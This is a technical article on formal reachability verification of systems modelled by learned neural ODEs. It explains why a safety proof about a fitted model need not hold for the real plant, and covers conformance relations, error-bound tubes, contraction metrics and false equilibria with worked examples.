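# Verifying systems against learned neural ODE dynamics: what the proof says about the real system

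## What a reachability proof about a fitted model establishes

Reachability analysis is a family of methods for proving that a dynamical system, such as a drone under its autopilot, never enters a set of dangerous states. Unlike a simulation, which follows one trajectory, a reachability computation bounds the states the system can reach at each moment from every allowed initial state, under every allowed input and disturbance. If those bounds contain no dangerous states, the analyst has a mathematical proof of safety.

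The computation needs equations of motion. For some systems, such as a robot arm pushing a loose object across a table, nobody has accurate ones, so engineers may train a neural network on recordings of the system and use the network as the equations. The proof is then about the network, and training does not make the network's dynamics identical to those of the real system, which control engineers call the plant. The soundness gap is the difference between what the analyst has proved about the fitted model and what holds for the plant.

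### Neural ODEs and how engineers fit them

An ordinary differential equation (ODE) gives the velocity of a state as a function of that state. A neural ODE is an ODE whose right-hand side is a neural network:

ẋ(t) = f̂(x(t), u(t)), x(0) = x₀.

Here x is the state (for a pendulum, its angle and angular velocity), u is the input (motor commands and disturbances), and f̂ is the network, which outputs the state's velocity ẋ. To make a prediction, a numerical solver starts at x₀ and follows the velocities the network outputs. *TNODEV* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026), which presents a verification tool for such models, traces the idea to work from 1992 and to a 2018 paper by Chen and colleagues. In the models considered here, the state is physical and time is clock time, unlike in neural ODEs that classify images, where "time" has no physical meaning.

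Fitting begins with recorded trajectories of the plant. The training program takes a recorded initial state, integrates f̂ forward under the recorded inputs, and compares the predicted states x̂ with the recorded ones. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss such as

L = (1/MT) Σₘ Σₜ wₜ ‖xₜ⁽ᵐ⁾ − x̂ₜ⁽ᵐ⁾‖²

over M recordings of T steps each, where the factors wₜ can make later steps count for more. This loss is an average, and it runs only over states that the recordings visited. A small L is therefore compatible with a large error at a state that the plant rarely or never passed through while somebody was recording. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe the practical result: conventional models capture the most likely behaviour, and the mismatch with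 the plant can hide unsafe behaviour until late-stage testing, when a redesign costs most.

### Reachable sets and flowpipes

Fix a set X₀ of initial states and a set 𝒰 of allowed input signals, and write φ(t; x₀, u) for the state that the fitted model reaches at time t. The reachable set at time t is

R(t) = { φ(t; x₀, u) : x₀ ∈ X₀, u ∈ 𝒰 }.

Tools can compute R(t) exactly only in special cases. Otherwise they compute an enclosure, which is a set with a simple shape, such as a box, that contains R(t). A flowpipe is a sequence of enclosures that covers the whole interval from 0 to T, including the times between steps.

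One standard construction appears in DiffReach, the tool that Shen and Chou (2026) present in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*. It represents a set by a Taylor model: a polynomial in the initial state and time, plus an interval that covers whatever the polynomial leaves out. The algorithm cuts the time span into short steps. On each step it takes a rough guess g₀ of the solution and improves it by Picard iteration, which inserts the guess into the differential equation and integrates:

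gⱼ₊₁(x₀, τ) = x₀ + ∫₀^τ f̂(gⱼ(x₀, s)) ds.

After a few rounds the algorithm has a polynomial p, and it proposes an interval I for the remainder. To check this interval, it runs the iteration once more on the whole set p + I. If the result lies inside p + I, a fixed-point argument proves that the exact solution stays inside p + I for the entire step. If not, the algorithm enlarges I and tries again. The set at the end of one step becomes the starting set of the next. When the iteration has to evaluate the network on a set of states, it uses linear upper and lower bounds on the network's output, which a separate procedure derives by working backwards through the layers.

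An enclosure is sound if it contains every state the model can reach from any x₀ in X₀ under any allowed input. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, call their method "sound and incomplete". Every run of the model ends in the computed set, but the set may also contain points that no run reaches. A flowpipe that stays clear of the unsafe set therefore proves the model safe, while one that touches it may contain an unsafe run or may only be too wide. TNODEV accordingly has three verdicts: SAFE, FALSIFIED (a simulation has found an actual unsafe run) and UNKNOWN.

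### The statement that the proof makes

Written out with its quantifiers, a successful reachability proof about a fitted model is the statement

for every x₀ ∈ X₀, every u ∈ 𝒰 and every t ∈ [0, T]: φ(t; x₀, u) ∉ X_unsafe,

where φ is the solution of ẋ = f̂(x, u). The statement involves the initial states, the inputs, the horizon, the unsafe set and f̂. The plant's true dynamics f do not occur in it. Swap the plant for a different one, and the theorem remains exactly as true as before.

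Shen and Chou's DiffReach accepts either textbook equations or a learned neural ODE as the model of the plant. When the model is learned, they write, "Guarantees are with respect to the learned dynamics". They add that a user could widen the sets by a calibrated bound on the model error, the difference f − f̂ between the true and learned dynamics at a given state and input. The caveat matters more because their training procedure adds a penalty on the size of the certified sets to the prediction loss. A small reachable set therefore results partly from the training objective, and only the prediction loss ties it to the plant.

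A safety proof about a fitted model can be correct even when the plant is unsafe. For example, let the fitted model be f̂(x) = −0.1x, let the initial set X₀ be the interval from −1 to 1, and let every x of 1.2 or more be unsafe. Every trajectory of f̂ shrinks towards 0, so the model starting in X₀ provably never reaches the unsafe set. But if the plant obeys f(x) = −0.1x + 0.15, its trajectory from x₀ = 1 is x(t) = 1.5 − 0.5e^(−0.1t), which enters the unsafe set after about 5.1 time units.

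Manzanas Lopez and colleagues verified a standard benchmark in which a neural-network controller keeps a car at a distance from the car ahead. They used three plant models: the benchmark's own equations, a linear neural ODE and a nonlinear one, both trained on simulation data. All three verifications succeeded, and the reachable sets looked much alike. The original equations gave the smallest sets and the linear network the largest, though the sizes reflect both differences between the models and how loose each enclosure was. Computing time varied far more, from 0.86 seconds for the linear network to 14.9 for the original equations and 998.7 for the nonlinear network. The agreement is encouraging, but establishing it required all three proofs. Neither proof about a network implies the one about the original equations, and that proof isn't possible for a physical plant, which comes without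 equations to give the tool.

Counterexamples found in a learned model also need to be checked against the real system. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, search a learned model for inputs that violate a specification, replay each candidate on the original system, and use the spurious ones to refine the model. One replay can confirm or reject a counterexample, but no number of replays can confirm that a safety proof holds for the original system, because the proof covers infinitely many initial states and inputs.

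### Three discrepancies between a flowpipe and the plant

The numerical solver may deviate from the continuous flow. TNODEV, for instance, computes its interval bounds with a numerical ODE solver, so the bounds are only as exact as that solver.

The enclosure is also larger than the exact reachable set. With a sound method, this excess can cause false alarms but never a false proof, and more computation reduces it. Shen and Chou followed a simulated quadrotor under a neural controller over a horizon five times longer than in their main tests. Among the runs whose sets stayed finite, the median certified volume was 18.6 times the volume found by dense sampling. Splitting the initial set into eight parts lowered the ratio to 6.2.

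The discrepancy between model and plant can go in either direction, and a finer flowpipe does not reduce it, because refining the flowpipe only gives a more accurate computation of f̂'s behavior. Reducing the discrepancy requires information about the plant.

### Conformance relations

Proofs by formal methods are "only relative to the model that was used", according to the *Report on Conformance Testing of Application Models* from the European research project UnCoVerCPS. Their results carry over to the real system, or plant, through conformance, a relation under which a property of the model is also a property of the plant. The survey *Model Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares several such relations and gives guidance on choosing one. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) defines three of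 them in discrete time. A test case specifies an intended initial state and an intended sequence of inputs. Because of disturbances, repeated runs of one test case can give different outputs, meaning sensor measurements.

Reachset conformance requires that, for every test case and at every time step, the set of outputs the model can produce contains the set the plant can produce. If the model cannot reach an output at some step, the plant cannot either, which is what a proof of collision avoidance needs. Lützow and Althoff (2024) note in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* that reachset conformance is necessary and sufficient for safety properties of this kind to carry over from the model to the plant.

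Trace conformance requires every output sequence of the plant to also be an output sequence of the model. This requirement is stricter, but it lets more properties transfer. If the model satisfies a property of the outputs that linear temporal logic can express, such as "whenever the brake light comes on, the speed falls within two steps", then the plant satisfies it too.

Simulation conformance also requires the model to reproduce every joint sequence of internal states and outputs that the plant can produce. Properties proved about the model's state then also hold for the plant, including properties of quantities that do not appear in the output. Testing this relation requires measurements of the full state, which many plants do not provide.

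Lützow and colleagues use a pendulum to show why the step-by-step comparison loses information. The pendulum hangs at rest with no motor acting on it, and the sensor reads only the angle. The only uncertainty is an initial disturbance that shifts the angle by either +a or −a. The angular velocity is still zero after the shift, so in their discrete-time model the angle at step 2 equals the angle at step 1. The reachable set at each step is {−a, a}. Combining these sets step by step admits four sequences, including (a, −a), but the pendulum can produce only (a, a) and (−a, −a).

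To extend their example, suppose this pendulum is the model and the plant is a device whose angle always flips from a to −a or from −a to a. The plant and model have the same reachable sets, so the model is reachset-conformant. A proof on the model that the angle never exceeds a therefore holds for the plant, but a proof that the pendulum stays on the side where it started does not, because the plant switches sides on every run. Trace conformance rules this model out, because the plant produces the sequence (a, −a) and the model does not. Even a trace-conformant model may produce the correct angles with the wrong angular velocities, so a proven limit on angular velocity carries over only under simulation conformance.

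Satisfying the stricter relations can require larger output sets. In experiments by Lützow and colleagues on a simulated pendulum and planar quadrotor, the reachset-conformant models reproduced none of the plant's unseen sequences. The simulation-conformant models satisfied all three relations, but for the quadrotor their output sets were about two-thirds larger per output dimension.

A neural ODE alone has a single trajectory for each initial state and input, so the smallest deviation of the plant breaks containment. Engineers restore it by replacing the ODE with a differential inclusion, whose right-hand side is a set of possible velocities:

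ẋ ∈ { f̂(x, u) + e : ‖e‖ ≤ ε }.

Suppose that ‖f(x, u) − f̂(x, u)‖ ≤ ε for every state and input in some validity domain D. Then, while the plant stays in D, the inclusion allows its velocity, so every plant trajectory is also a trajectory of the inclusion. If the flowpipe of the inclusion lies in the interior of D, the plant cannot leave D within the horizon, and a safety proof for the inclusion also holds for the plant. The argument uses the true dynamics f only through this inequality. In the one-dimensional example, the upper edge of the inclusion's reachable set starts at 1 and moves towards 10ε. With ε = 0.15 it crosses 1.2, and the verification correctly fails. With any ε below 0.12 it stays under 1.2 for all time, and the proof covers every plant whose velocity is within ε of the fitted model's.

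### Where an error bound can come from

The inequality must hold at infinitely many states of the plant, but recordings contain only finitely many. Lützow and Althoff note that, for the same reason, an engineer can check reachset conformance on the given samples but cannot prove it in general. Data alone therefore cannot establish an error bound ε.

The bound on the model's error can rest on an assumption. Physics may limit the size of a force that the model leaves out, or the engineer may assume a limit on how fast the error f − f̂ changes from one state to the next, which extends the errors measured at recorded states to the states between them. Given the assumption, the proof holds without further conditions, but no finite experiment can fully confirm the assumption.

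Another approach is to prove safety for every model that agrees with the recordings up to an assumed limit on the noise, instead of for a single fitted model. Lützow and Althoff point out that this limit is hard to choose. If it is too high, the set of models is too large to be useful, and if it is too low, no model may fit the recordings.

The remaining route is statistical. The engineer makes the uncertainty just large enough to cover the recorded runs, then uses a theorem about random sampling to bound how often a new run will fall outside it. For the pendulum, Lützow and colleagues calculate that 500 recorded runs give at least a 95 per cent probability of covering a new test case, with confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁶. That figure holds only if the new test case comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so a change in operating conditions can invalidate it.

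## From an error in the vector field to a tube around trajectories

An error bound ε limits only the difference in velocity between the plant and the fitted model on the validity domain D. But safety usually depends on where the plant goes, and a small error in velocity can add up to a large error in position. The engineer therefore needs a tube, a set that moves with the model's predicted trajectory and that the plant cannot leave.

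### Every plant trajectory solves the inclusion

Take a plant trajectory x(t) that stays in D, and define

d(t) = ẋ(t) − f̂(x(t)).

Since ẋ(t) = f(x(t)), the vector d(t) is the model error at the plant's current state, and its length is at most ε. Rearranging gives

ẋ(t) = f̂(x(t)) + d(t), ‖d(t)‖ ≤ ε,

which is the differential inclusion ẋ ∈ f̂(x) + εB written out, where B is the unit ball (all vectors of length 1 or less). The plant's trajectory is therefore one of the inclusion's solutions. A flowpipe that encloses every solution from X₀ also encloses the plant.

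*Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) proves a slightly more general form of this, in which the plant has its own disturbance, such as wind, of size up to δ. The network must then match f to within ε − δ, so that, by the triangle inequality, it stays within ε of the disturbed dynamics. The proof does not need f to be smooth, and it holds even if several trajectories can start from one state.

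The inclusion also has trajectories that the plant cannot follow, because d(t) may take a new value each time the state returns to the same point, even though a plant with fixed dynamics has only one velocity there. These extra trajectories can cause false alarms even when the enclosure is exact.

### Why the tube must stay inside D

The argument so far assumed that the plant stays in D, which is part of what the engineer wants to prove. A first-exit argument removes this circularity. The engineer computes the flowpipe as if the bound ε held everywhere, and checks that it lies in the interior of D from time 0 to T. Trajectories are continuous, so if the plant left D during that time, there would be a first time τ at which it touched the boundary. Up to τ the plant would be in D, so the error bound would hold and x(t) would solve the inclusion. Then x(τ) would lie in the flowpipe, and so in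 the interior of D, which contradicts its being on the boundary. The plant therefore stays in D until T.

Skipping this check can produce a false proof. In the earlier example, f̂(x) = −0.1x, initial states lie between −1 and 1, and x ≥ 1.2 is unsafe. Suppose the error bound ε = 0.11 holds only on D = [−1.05, 1.05]. The upper edge of the inclusion's reachable set is 1.1 − 0.1e^(−0.1t), which never reaches 1.1, so a tool that ignored D would report safety for all time. But the edge crosses 1.05 after about 6.9 time units, and beyond 1.05 the bound no longer constrains the plant's velocity. A plant with f(x) = −0.1x + 0.11 up to 1.05, and an extra velocity of x − 1.05 beyond it, satisfies the error bound on D. Starting from 1, it becomes unsafe after about 10.6 time units.

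The theorem of Abate and colleagues has the same restriction in its definitions, under which a curve is a trajectory only while it stays in the region of interest. An analyst who applies the theorem to a plant has to show separately that the plant's state stays in that region.

### Two formulas for the width of the tube

A flowpipe computation can be expensive, and two classical formulas give a tube by hand. Let z(t) be the fitted model's trajectory from the same initial state, and let e = x − z. Then

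ė = [f(x) − f̂(x)] + [f̂(x) − f̂(z)].

The first bracket has length at most ε. If f̂ has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that its outputs at two states differ by at most L times the distance between the states, then the second bracket has length at most L‖e‖. Integrating gives ‖e(t)‖ ≤ ∫₀ᵗ (ε + L‖e(s)‖) ds. By Grönwall's lemma, ‖e‖ cannot exceed the solution of r′ = ε + Lr with r(0) = 0, so

‖e(T)‖ ≤ (ε/L)(e^(LT) − 1).

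If the plant starts a distance r₀ from the model, the bound grows by r₀e^(LT). The formula needs only the network's Lipschitz constant, L, and the weights give an upper limit for it. Jha and George (2026), in *Approximation and Controllability of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems*, calculate this limit for networks with one hidden layer. For each output, they multiply the absolute value of each hidden unit's outgoing weight by the length of its incoming weight vector and add up the products. They then take the square root of the sum of the squared totals. These totals ignore cancellation between units, so the result may be well above the true constant, and the bound grows exponentially with any overestimate of L.

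The logarithmic-norm bound replaces L with a number that can be negative. For the ordinary Euclidean length, the logarithmic norm of a matrix A is the largest eigenvalue of its symmetric part, (A + Aᵀ)/2. Let μ be an upper limit on the logarithmic norm of the Jacobian of f̂ (its matrix of partial derivatives) over a convex region that contains both trajectories. Then

½ d/dt ‖e‖² = eᵀė ≤ μ‖e‖² + ε‖e‖,

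and dividing by ‖e‖ gives a growth rate of at most ε + μ‖e‖. Solving as before,

‖e(T)‖ ≤ (ε/μ)(e^(μT) − 1),

or εT if μ = 0. When μ is negative, the tube never grows wider than ε/|μ|, however long the horizon.

The two bounds can differ enormously. Take the linear field f̂(x) = Ax with

A = [[−1, √3], [−√3, −1]].

Its trajectories spiral in towards the origin. The matrix stretches every vector by a factor of exactly 2, so L = 2. Its symmetric part is minus the identity, so μ = −1. With ε = 0.05 and T = 3:

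| Bound | Calculation | Radius of the tube |
|---|---|---|
| Grönwall | (0.05/2)(e⁶ − 1) | about 10.1 |
| Logarithmic norm | 0.05(1 − e⁻³) | about 0.048 |

A model trajectory that starts at distance 1 from the origin is at distance 0.05 by then, so a tube of radius 10 is useless. The Lipschitz constant L measures how much the velocity changes between neighbouring states, regardless of whether the change pushes trajectories apart, pulls them together or only turns them. Here most of L comes from rotation, which does not separate trajectories.

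The logarithmic-norm bound is exact for this field, because an error of constant size 0.05 that rotates in step with the field pushes the state away by exactly 0.05(1 − e⁻³). The Grönwall bound is also exact for some fields. For f̂(x) = 2x, trajectories separate, L and μ are both 2, and a constant error of 0.05 produces a deviation of 10.1. Improving on the Grönwall bound therefore requires more information about f̂ than L.

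Either formula gives a single radius, which widens the tube equally in every direction. Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet*, avoid this in a related problem, comparing a neural ODE after one time unit with the network obtained by taking one large solver step. They compute a set that contains every possible error vector, so the bound can differ by direction, and add that set to the reachable set of one model to verify the other. An earlier scalar bound multiplied the largest local error by (e^L − 1)/L, a factor always above 1.

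### Contraction metrics for learned models

A system can be stable and still have a positive logarithmic norm. A pendulum with friction, ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = −sin x₁ − x₂, comes to rest from any small swing, but the logarithmic norm of its Jacobian is about 0.05 at an angle of 1 radian and 0.21 at a right angle. The Euclidean distance between two trajectories can therefore grow for a while before it shrinks, and a bound that uses the largest μ keeps growing even after the distance starts to shrink.

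The remedy is to measure distance with a contraction metric, which assigns to each state x a positive definite matrix M(x) and gives a small displacement δ the length √(δᵀM(x)δ). The engineer looks for a metric in which trajectories approach each other at some rate λ > 0. If the system does not contract by itself, a feedback controller that tracks a planned trajectory may make it contract.

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021), in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, build tubes for learned dynamics in this way. They train neural networks for the dynamics, and a metric and a controller to go with them. Let R be the distance in the metric between the plant and its planned trajectory, and let m₁ and m₂ be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of M over D. Their starting inequality is equivalent to

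R′ ≤ −λR + √m₂ ‖d(t)‖.

With a constant bound ‖d‖ ≤ ε and no initial deviation, the Euclidean deviation is at most √(m₂/m₁) · (ε/λ)(1 − e^(−λT)). This is the logarithmic-norm bound with λ in place of −μ, multiplied by √(m₂/m₁) to convert between the two ways of measuring distance.

A constant ε suits learned models badly, because the error is small near the training data and may be large far from it. Chou and colleagues therefore let the bound vary. At a state and input (x, u), it is the smallest value, over all training points i, of

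Lₑ · (distance from (x, u) to point i) + (error measured at point i),

where Lₑ is a Lipschitz constant of the model error. They define a trusted domain D as the union of balls around the training points, and their planner accepts a trajectory only if the whole tube around it stays inside D and clear of obstacles.

The varying bound makes the tube's width depend on itself. The further the plant strays from its plan, the further it may be from the data, and the feedback needed to bring it back adds a deviation in the input. Suppose that the feedback is at most k times the deviation and that the error bound along the plan itself is at most c. Substituting into the inequality above shows that the tube stays bounded if

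λ > Lₑ(1 + k)√(m₂/m₁).

The bound on the tube's radius stays finite only if contraction is faster than the growth of the model error. With λ = 1, a Euclidean metric, c = 0.05 and Lₑ(1 + k) = 0.4, the bound approaches 0.05/0.6, or about 0.083, instead of the 0.05 it would approach if Lₑ were 0. With the same λ, the bound grows without limit if Lₑ(1 + k) is 1 or more.

The guarantee is probabilistic, because Chou and colleagues estimate Lₑ from random samples and check the contraction conditions only with a given probability. It also requires that some controller can stabilise the plant around the planned trajectories. Chou and colleagues tested the method on a four-dimensional car, a six-dimensional quadrotor and a 22-dimensional task of moving a deformable object. Planners that ignored the tube or the trusted domain sometimes lost control of the system, partly because a planner optimising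 a trajectory tends to find places where the learned model's errors make the trajectory look better than it is.

### Giving ε to a flowpipe tool

For most nonlinear fields, a flowpipe of the inclusion is tighter than a formula because the tool that computes it accounts for how the field changes from place to place. The tool treats the model error as an unknown disturbance d(t). If it integrates a polynomial plus an interval over a short step of length h, the error can move each coordinate by at most εh, so the tool adds the interval [−εh, εh] before checking that the enclosure is valid.

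The disturbance d must be free to vary during the run. Tools handle a control input held between updates by adding it to the state as an unknown constant, with ḋ = 0, but doing the same for d would make the proof unsound. For the spiralling field above, a constant error of size 0.05 moves the state by only 0.024 at T = 3, while an error of the same size that varies over time can move it by 0.048. A tube computed with constant errors would therefore be half as wide as it should be.

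*A Müller approach for reachability* (Jaulin, 2026) presents a simple method that allows varying disturbances, building on a theorem Müller published in 1927. It encloses the state in a box and writes one differential equation for each face. The lower face in coordinate i moves at the minimum of f̂ᵢ over that face, minus ε, and the upper face moves at the maximum of f̂ᵢ over that face, plus ε. No trajectory can overtake a face, so the box always contains the plant's state.

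Boxes give loose bounds when the field rotates. For the spiralling field, these equations give a half-width of about 0.55 at T = 3, more than ten times the exact value. Jaulin found the same problem with the damped pendulum, where the box diverged within six time units although the pendulum is stable. In coordinates that move with the linearised flow along a reference trajectory, the enclosure settled near the resting position over a run of 20 time units. By the accompanying theorem, the overestimate is negligible for small uncertainties. However, the theorem assumes that the input uncertainty is much smaller than the initial one, which may not hold for a model error that acts throughout the run.

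Specialised neural ODE tools have been slow to take up disturbances. Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate (2023), in *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction*, knew of no neural ODE tool that could handle one. They excluded GoTube and NNV for this reason, and turned to general tools. The position in 2026 is only a little better:

| Tool | Can it take ε as a disturbance? |
|---|---|
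| GoTube | No, according to Edwards and colleagues |
| NNV | No, according to Edwards and colleagues |
| TNODEV (2026) | Not as published: the model of Sayed and colleagues is ẋ = f̂(x) with uncertain initial states |
| DiffReach (2026) | Not in the algorithm that Shen and Chou published |
| Flow\* | Yes, if the user writes the network out as a formula |
| SpaceEx | Yes, for ReLU networks converted to piecewise linear dynamics |
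| CORA | Yes, as an uncertain input to a general nonlinear system |

The obstacle seems to be more in the tools' interfaces than in the mathematics. NNV already passes the continuous part of a neural ODE to CORA. TNODEV computes its lower and upper bounds from a pair of coupled equations, so it would be enough to subtract ε from the lower-bound equation and add it to the upper-bound equation, provided that the preliminary tube over which TNODEV bounds the Jacobian also allows for the disturbance.

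Related work on neural-network controllers does include disturbances. *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (2024) trains a controller to keep the state inside a chosen polytope (a region with flat faces) under every piecewise continuous disturbance from a given set. If that set covers the model error and the polytope lies in D, a plant that starts in the polytope never leaves it.

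### Proving ε when f has a formula

The inclusion argument also works when the plant is a set of equations and the network simplifies them, and a computer can then prove the error bound ε. Abate and colleagues call the network together with its proven bound a neural abstraction. To build one, a learner trains a network N on sampled values of f. A solver for logical formulas over the real numbers then searches the whole region for a state x where ‖f(x) − N(x)‖ exceeds the allowed error. If the solver finds one, the learner adds that state to the training set and trains again. If the solver proves that none exists, the bound holds everywhere in the region.

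A network of ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, divides the region into polyhedra with linear dynamics in each, a form that SpaceEx can analyse. The method performed about as well as Flow\* on standard benchmarks. It also handled fields that violate the assumptions of Flow\* because they have infinitely steep slopes, such as the water tank ẋ = 1.5 − √x.

A larger ε makes for a simpler network but a wider flowpipe. Edwards and colleagues compared three kinds of network on a two-variable benchmark containing a cube root:

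| Network's output | Mean error bound | Mean flowpipe time for a 1-second horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise constant | 1.97 | 16 s |
| Piecewise linear | 0.12 | 4.4 s |
| Smooth (sigmoid) | 0.08 | 266 s |

Piecewise constant dynamics are the easiest to analyse, but here the large disturbance cancelled the advantage.

The solver is the bottleneck for larger networks. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, replace it with a faster check. They divide the region into boxes, approximate f in each box by a linear function with a proven error bound, and use a neural-network verifier to compare the network with that linear function. If the verifier reports a violation, they evaluate f at that state, which either confirms a counterexample or shows that the box needs splitting. Their method certified all ten test systems, using networks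 of three 64-unit layers, and took 95 seconds on a seven-dimensional spacecraft model. The solver dReal exceeded its one-hour limit on eight of the ten.

One of their experiments shows that a low average loss does not guarantee a small ε. A network that predicts 50 future states of a quadratic system had a mean squared error of 0.002 on validation data, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.045. With a tolerance of 0.1, the method certified 99.03 per cent of the domain but still found 29 counterexamples. An engineer can drop the uncertified boxes from D, but the first-exit argument then requires the tube to avoid the resulting holes as well as the outer edge.

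When the engineer has only data from the plant, there is no formula to search, so this procedure cannot prove that a violation is absent. Checking a suspected violation means putting the real plant into that state and measuring its velocity. Mathiesen and colleagues point out that their method needs only linear upper and lower bounds on f, not f itself, but for a physical plant those bounds have to come from an assumption about how f behaves between measurements. Approximation theorems do not solve this problem either. Jha and George prove that some network reproduces the trajectories of a broad class of controlled systems to any accuracy, but the theorem does not give the error of the network that a particular training run produced.

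A proven ε can also bound the error relative to the wrong system. Mathiesen and colleagues trained a large network on trajectories of the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic model, then trained a small one to imitate it. An 89-hour computation proved that the two networks differ by at most 0.6. If the large network is within ε₁ of the Lorenz system, the small one is within ε₁ + 0.6, but the proof does not bound ε₁.

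### A small trajectory error does not bound ε

Since the formulas turn a field error into a trajectory error, an engineer might hope to reverse them: measure how far the plant strays from the model's predictions, and infer ε. The inference fails. Let the fitted model be ẋ = 0 and let the plant be ẋ = sin(100t). From the same initial state the plant moves by

(1 − cos 100t)/100,

which always lies between 0 and 0.02. The velocity error reaches 1, fifty times the largest trajectory error. A sensor that takes readings every 2π/100 time units would record no deviation at all.

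The hidden error can matter once the motion changes. Consider a vehicle at position s along a track, with sideways position y. In the plant, ẏ = sin(100s), while the fitted model has ẏ = 0. Every test drive from s = 0 at speed 1 matches the model's prediction of y to within 0.02. If a new controller parks the vehicle at s = π/200, the vehicle drifts sideways at speed 1.

A measured residual over a short interval h gives only the average model error during that interval. To bound the error at each moment, the engineer also needs a limit on how fast it changes. If the error changes by at most K per time unit, it stays within Kh/2 of its average. For an error of sin(100t), K is 100, so an estimate accurate to 0.05 needs readings 0.001 time units apart. At that spacing, a position error of 0.0001 in one reading shifts the estimated velocity by 0.1. If the safety property concerns only positions,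 the engineer can avoid this problem by bounding the trajectory error directly, as conformal methods do, but the bound then applies only to the kind of motion that produced the data.

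## Wrong equilibria and wrong stability in fitted models

If the model error is bounded, the plant stays inside a tube around the model's prediction over a finite horizon. But some safety properties have no time limit. For example, a power grid should return to its operating point after a disturbance, however long that takes. These properties depend on where trajectories end up, which a small model error can change completely.

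Suppose the plant has dynamics f(x) = −0.01x and the fitted model has f̂(x) = +0.01x. On D = [−1, 1] they differ by at most 0.02. From x = 0.5, their states are only 0.01 apart after one time unit, so short recordings with ordinary sensor noise can hardly distinguish them. But from x = 0.1, the plant decays to 0.01 in about 230 time units, while the model grows to 1. If the roles are swapped, a proof that the fitted model always returns to 0 is correct, but the plant leaves D from any nonzero starting state.

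### Two tests for equilibria

An equilibrium is a state where the velocity is zero. An attractor is a set, such as a stable equilibrium or closed orbit, that nearby trajectories approach and then never leave. Its basin is the set of initial states whose trajectories approach it.

Suppose that ‖f − f̂‖ ≤ ε on D. At an equilibrium x̂ of the fitted model, f̂(x̂) = 0, so

‖f(x̂)‖ = ‖f(x̂) − f̂(x̂)‖ ≤ ε.

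The model can therefore have a false equilibrium x̂ only where the plant's speed is at most ε. By the same argument, ‖f̂(x*)‖ ≤ ε at every real equilibrium x* in D, so the model can miss a real equilibrium only in the region where ‖f̂‖ ≤ ε. An engineer can compute this region directly because f̂ is available. Checking the plant's speed at x̂ requires a measurement on the plant, because f is unknown.

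A fitted model can have a false attractor where the plant only slows down. Suppose the plant is f(x) = x² + 0.01 and the model is f̂(x) = x² − 0.01, so that ε = 0.02. Starting from x = −1, the model converges to −0.1. The plant has no equilibrium, and from the same start it slows to a speed of 0.01 at x = 0 and reaches x = 1 after about 29 time units.

The bound can also confirm that a real equilibrium exists. In one dimension, if f̂ is above ε at one end of an interval and below −ε at the other, a continuous f must change sign in between, so it has a zero there. The false equilibrium at −0.1 fails this check, because f̂ never falls below −0.01.

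Both tests apply only to equilibria. Suppose a plant's trajectories circle the origin, each at a constant distance. A fitted model that adds a radial velocity of 0.01r(1 − r²), where r is the distance from the origin, changes the field by less than 0.004 on the unit disc, but all its trajectories except the one at the origin converge to the circle r = 1. The speed on that circle is 1, so a test for slow regions will not find this false attractor.

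### Stability depends on the Jacobian

Near an equilibrium, trajectories converge if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian has a negative real part, and some diverge if any eigenvalue has a positive real part. The bound ε limits the size of the model error but not its slope, so it does not limit the error in the Jacobian. Suppose the plant's trajectories rotate about the origin at rate 1 and shrink toward it at rate 0.01, while the model's trajectories rotate at the same rate but grow at rate 0.01. The velocity error is 2 per cent of the plant's speed at every state, but the origin is stable in the plant and unstable in the model.

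To exclude this, the engineer needs a second bound, η, on the norm of the Jacobian of f − f̂. Suppose that the logarithmic norm of f̂'s Jacobian is at most −λ on a convex region around the model's equilibrium x̂, with λ > 0. The plant's logarithmic norm is then at most −λ + η. If η < λ, plant trajectories that stay in the region approach one another exponentially at a rate of at least λ − η.

If only ε is known, the logarithmic-norm bound on the tube still applies, with the model at rest at x̂. The effect of the plant's initial distance from x̂ dies out, so the plant converges to a ball of radius ε/λ around x̂, provided that the region contains both this ball and the ball around x̂ with the plant's initial state on its boundary. The bound does not determine how the plant behaves inside the ball of radius ε/λ. For f̂(x) = −x and f(x) = −x + 0.05 sin(100x), this radius is 0.05, and the ball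 contains three equilibria of the plant, an unstable one at 0 and stable ones at about ±0.026. The plant settles at one of the stable equilibria unless it starts at 0, which is close enough to the predicted state for many safety properties. In the opening example with the roles swapped, ε/λ is 2, so the ball is larger than D and the bound gives no conclusion.

If the second derivative of the model error along any line is at most K, a Taylor expansion gives η ≤ √(2εK) at states at least √(2ε/K) from the edge of D. Halving this bound on η requires cutting ε to a quarter of its value.

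### Errors from the solver used in training

Because training fits a numerical solution of the model to the recordings, the solver's own errors can end up in f̂. Lu and Tsai (2025), in *Artifacts of Numerical Integration in Learning Dynamical Systems*, analysed this for a single linear mode ẋ = λx, where the real part of λ is the growth rate and the imaginary part the frequency. Between samples h apart, the true state is multiplied by e^(λh). One solver step of the same length multiplies the model's state by p(λ̂h), where the function p depends on the solver. A perfect fit therefore means p(λ̂h) = e^(λh), which is generally different from λ̂ = λ. For two simple solvers this gives

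explicit Euler: λ̂ = (e^(λh) − 1)/h,
implicit Euler: λ̂ = (1 − e^(−λh))/h.

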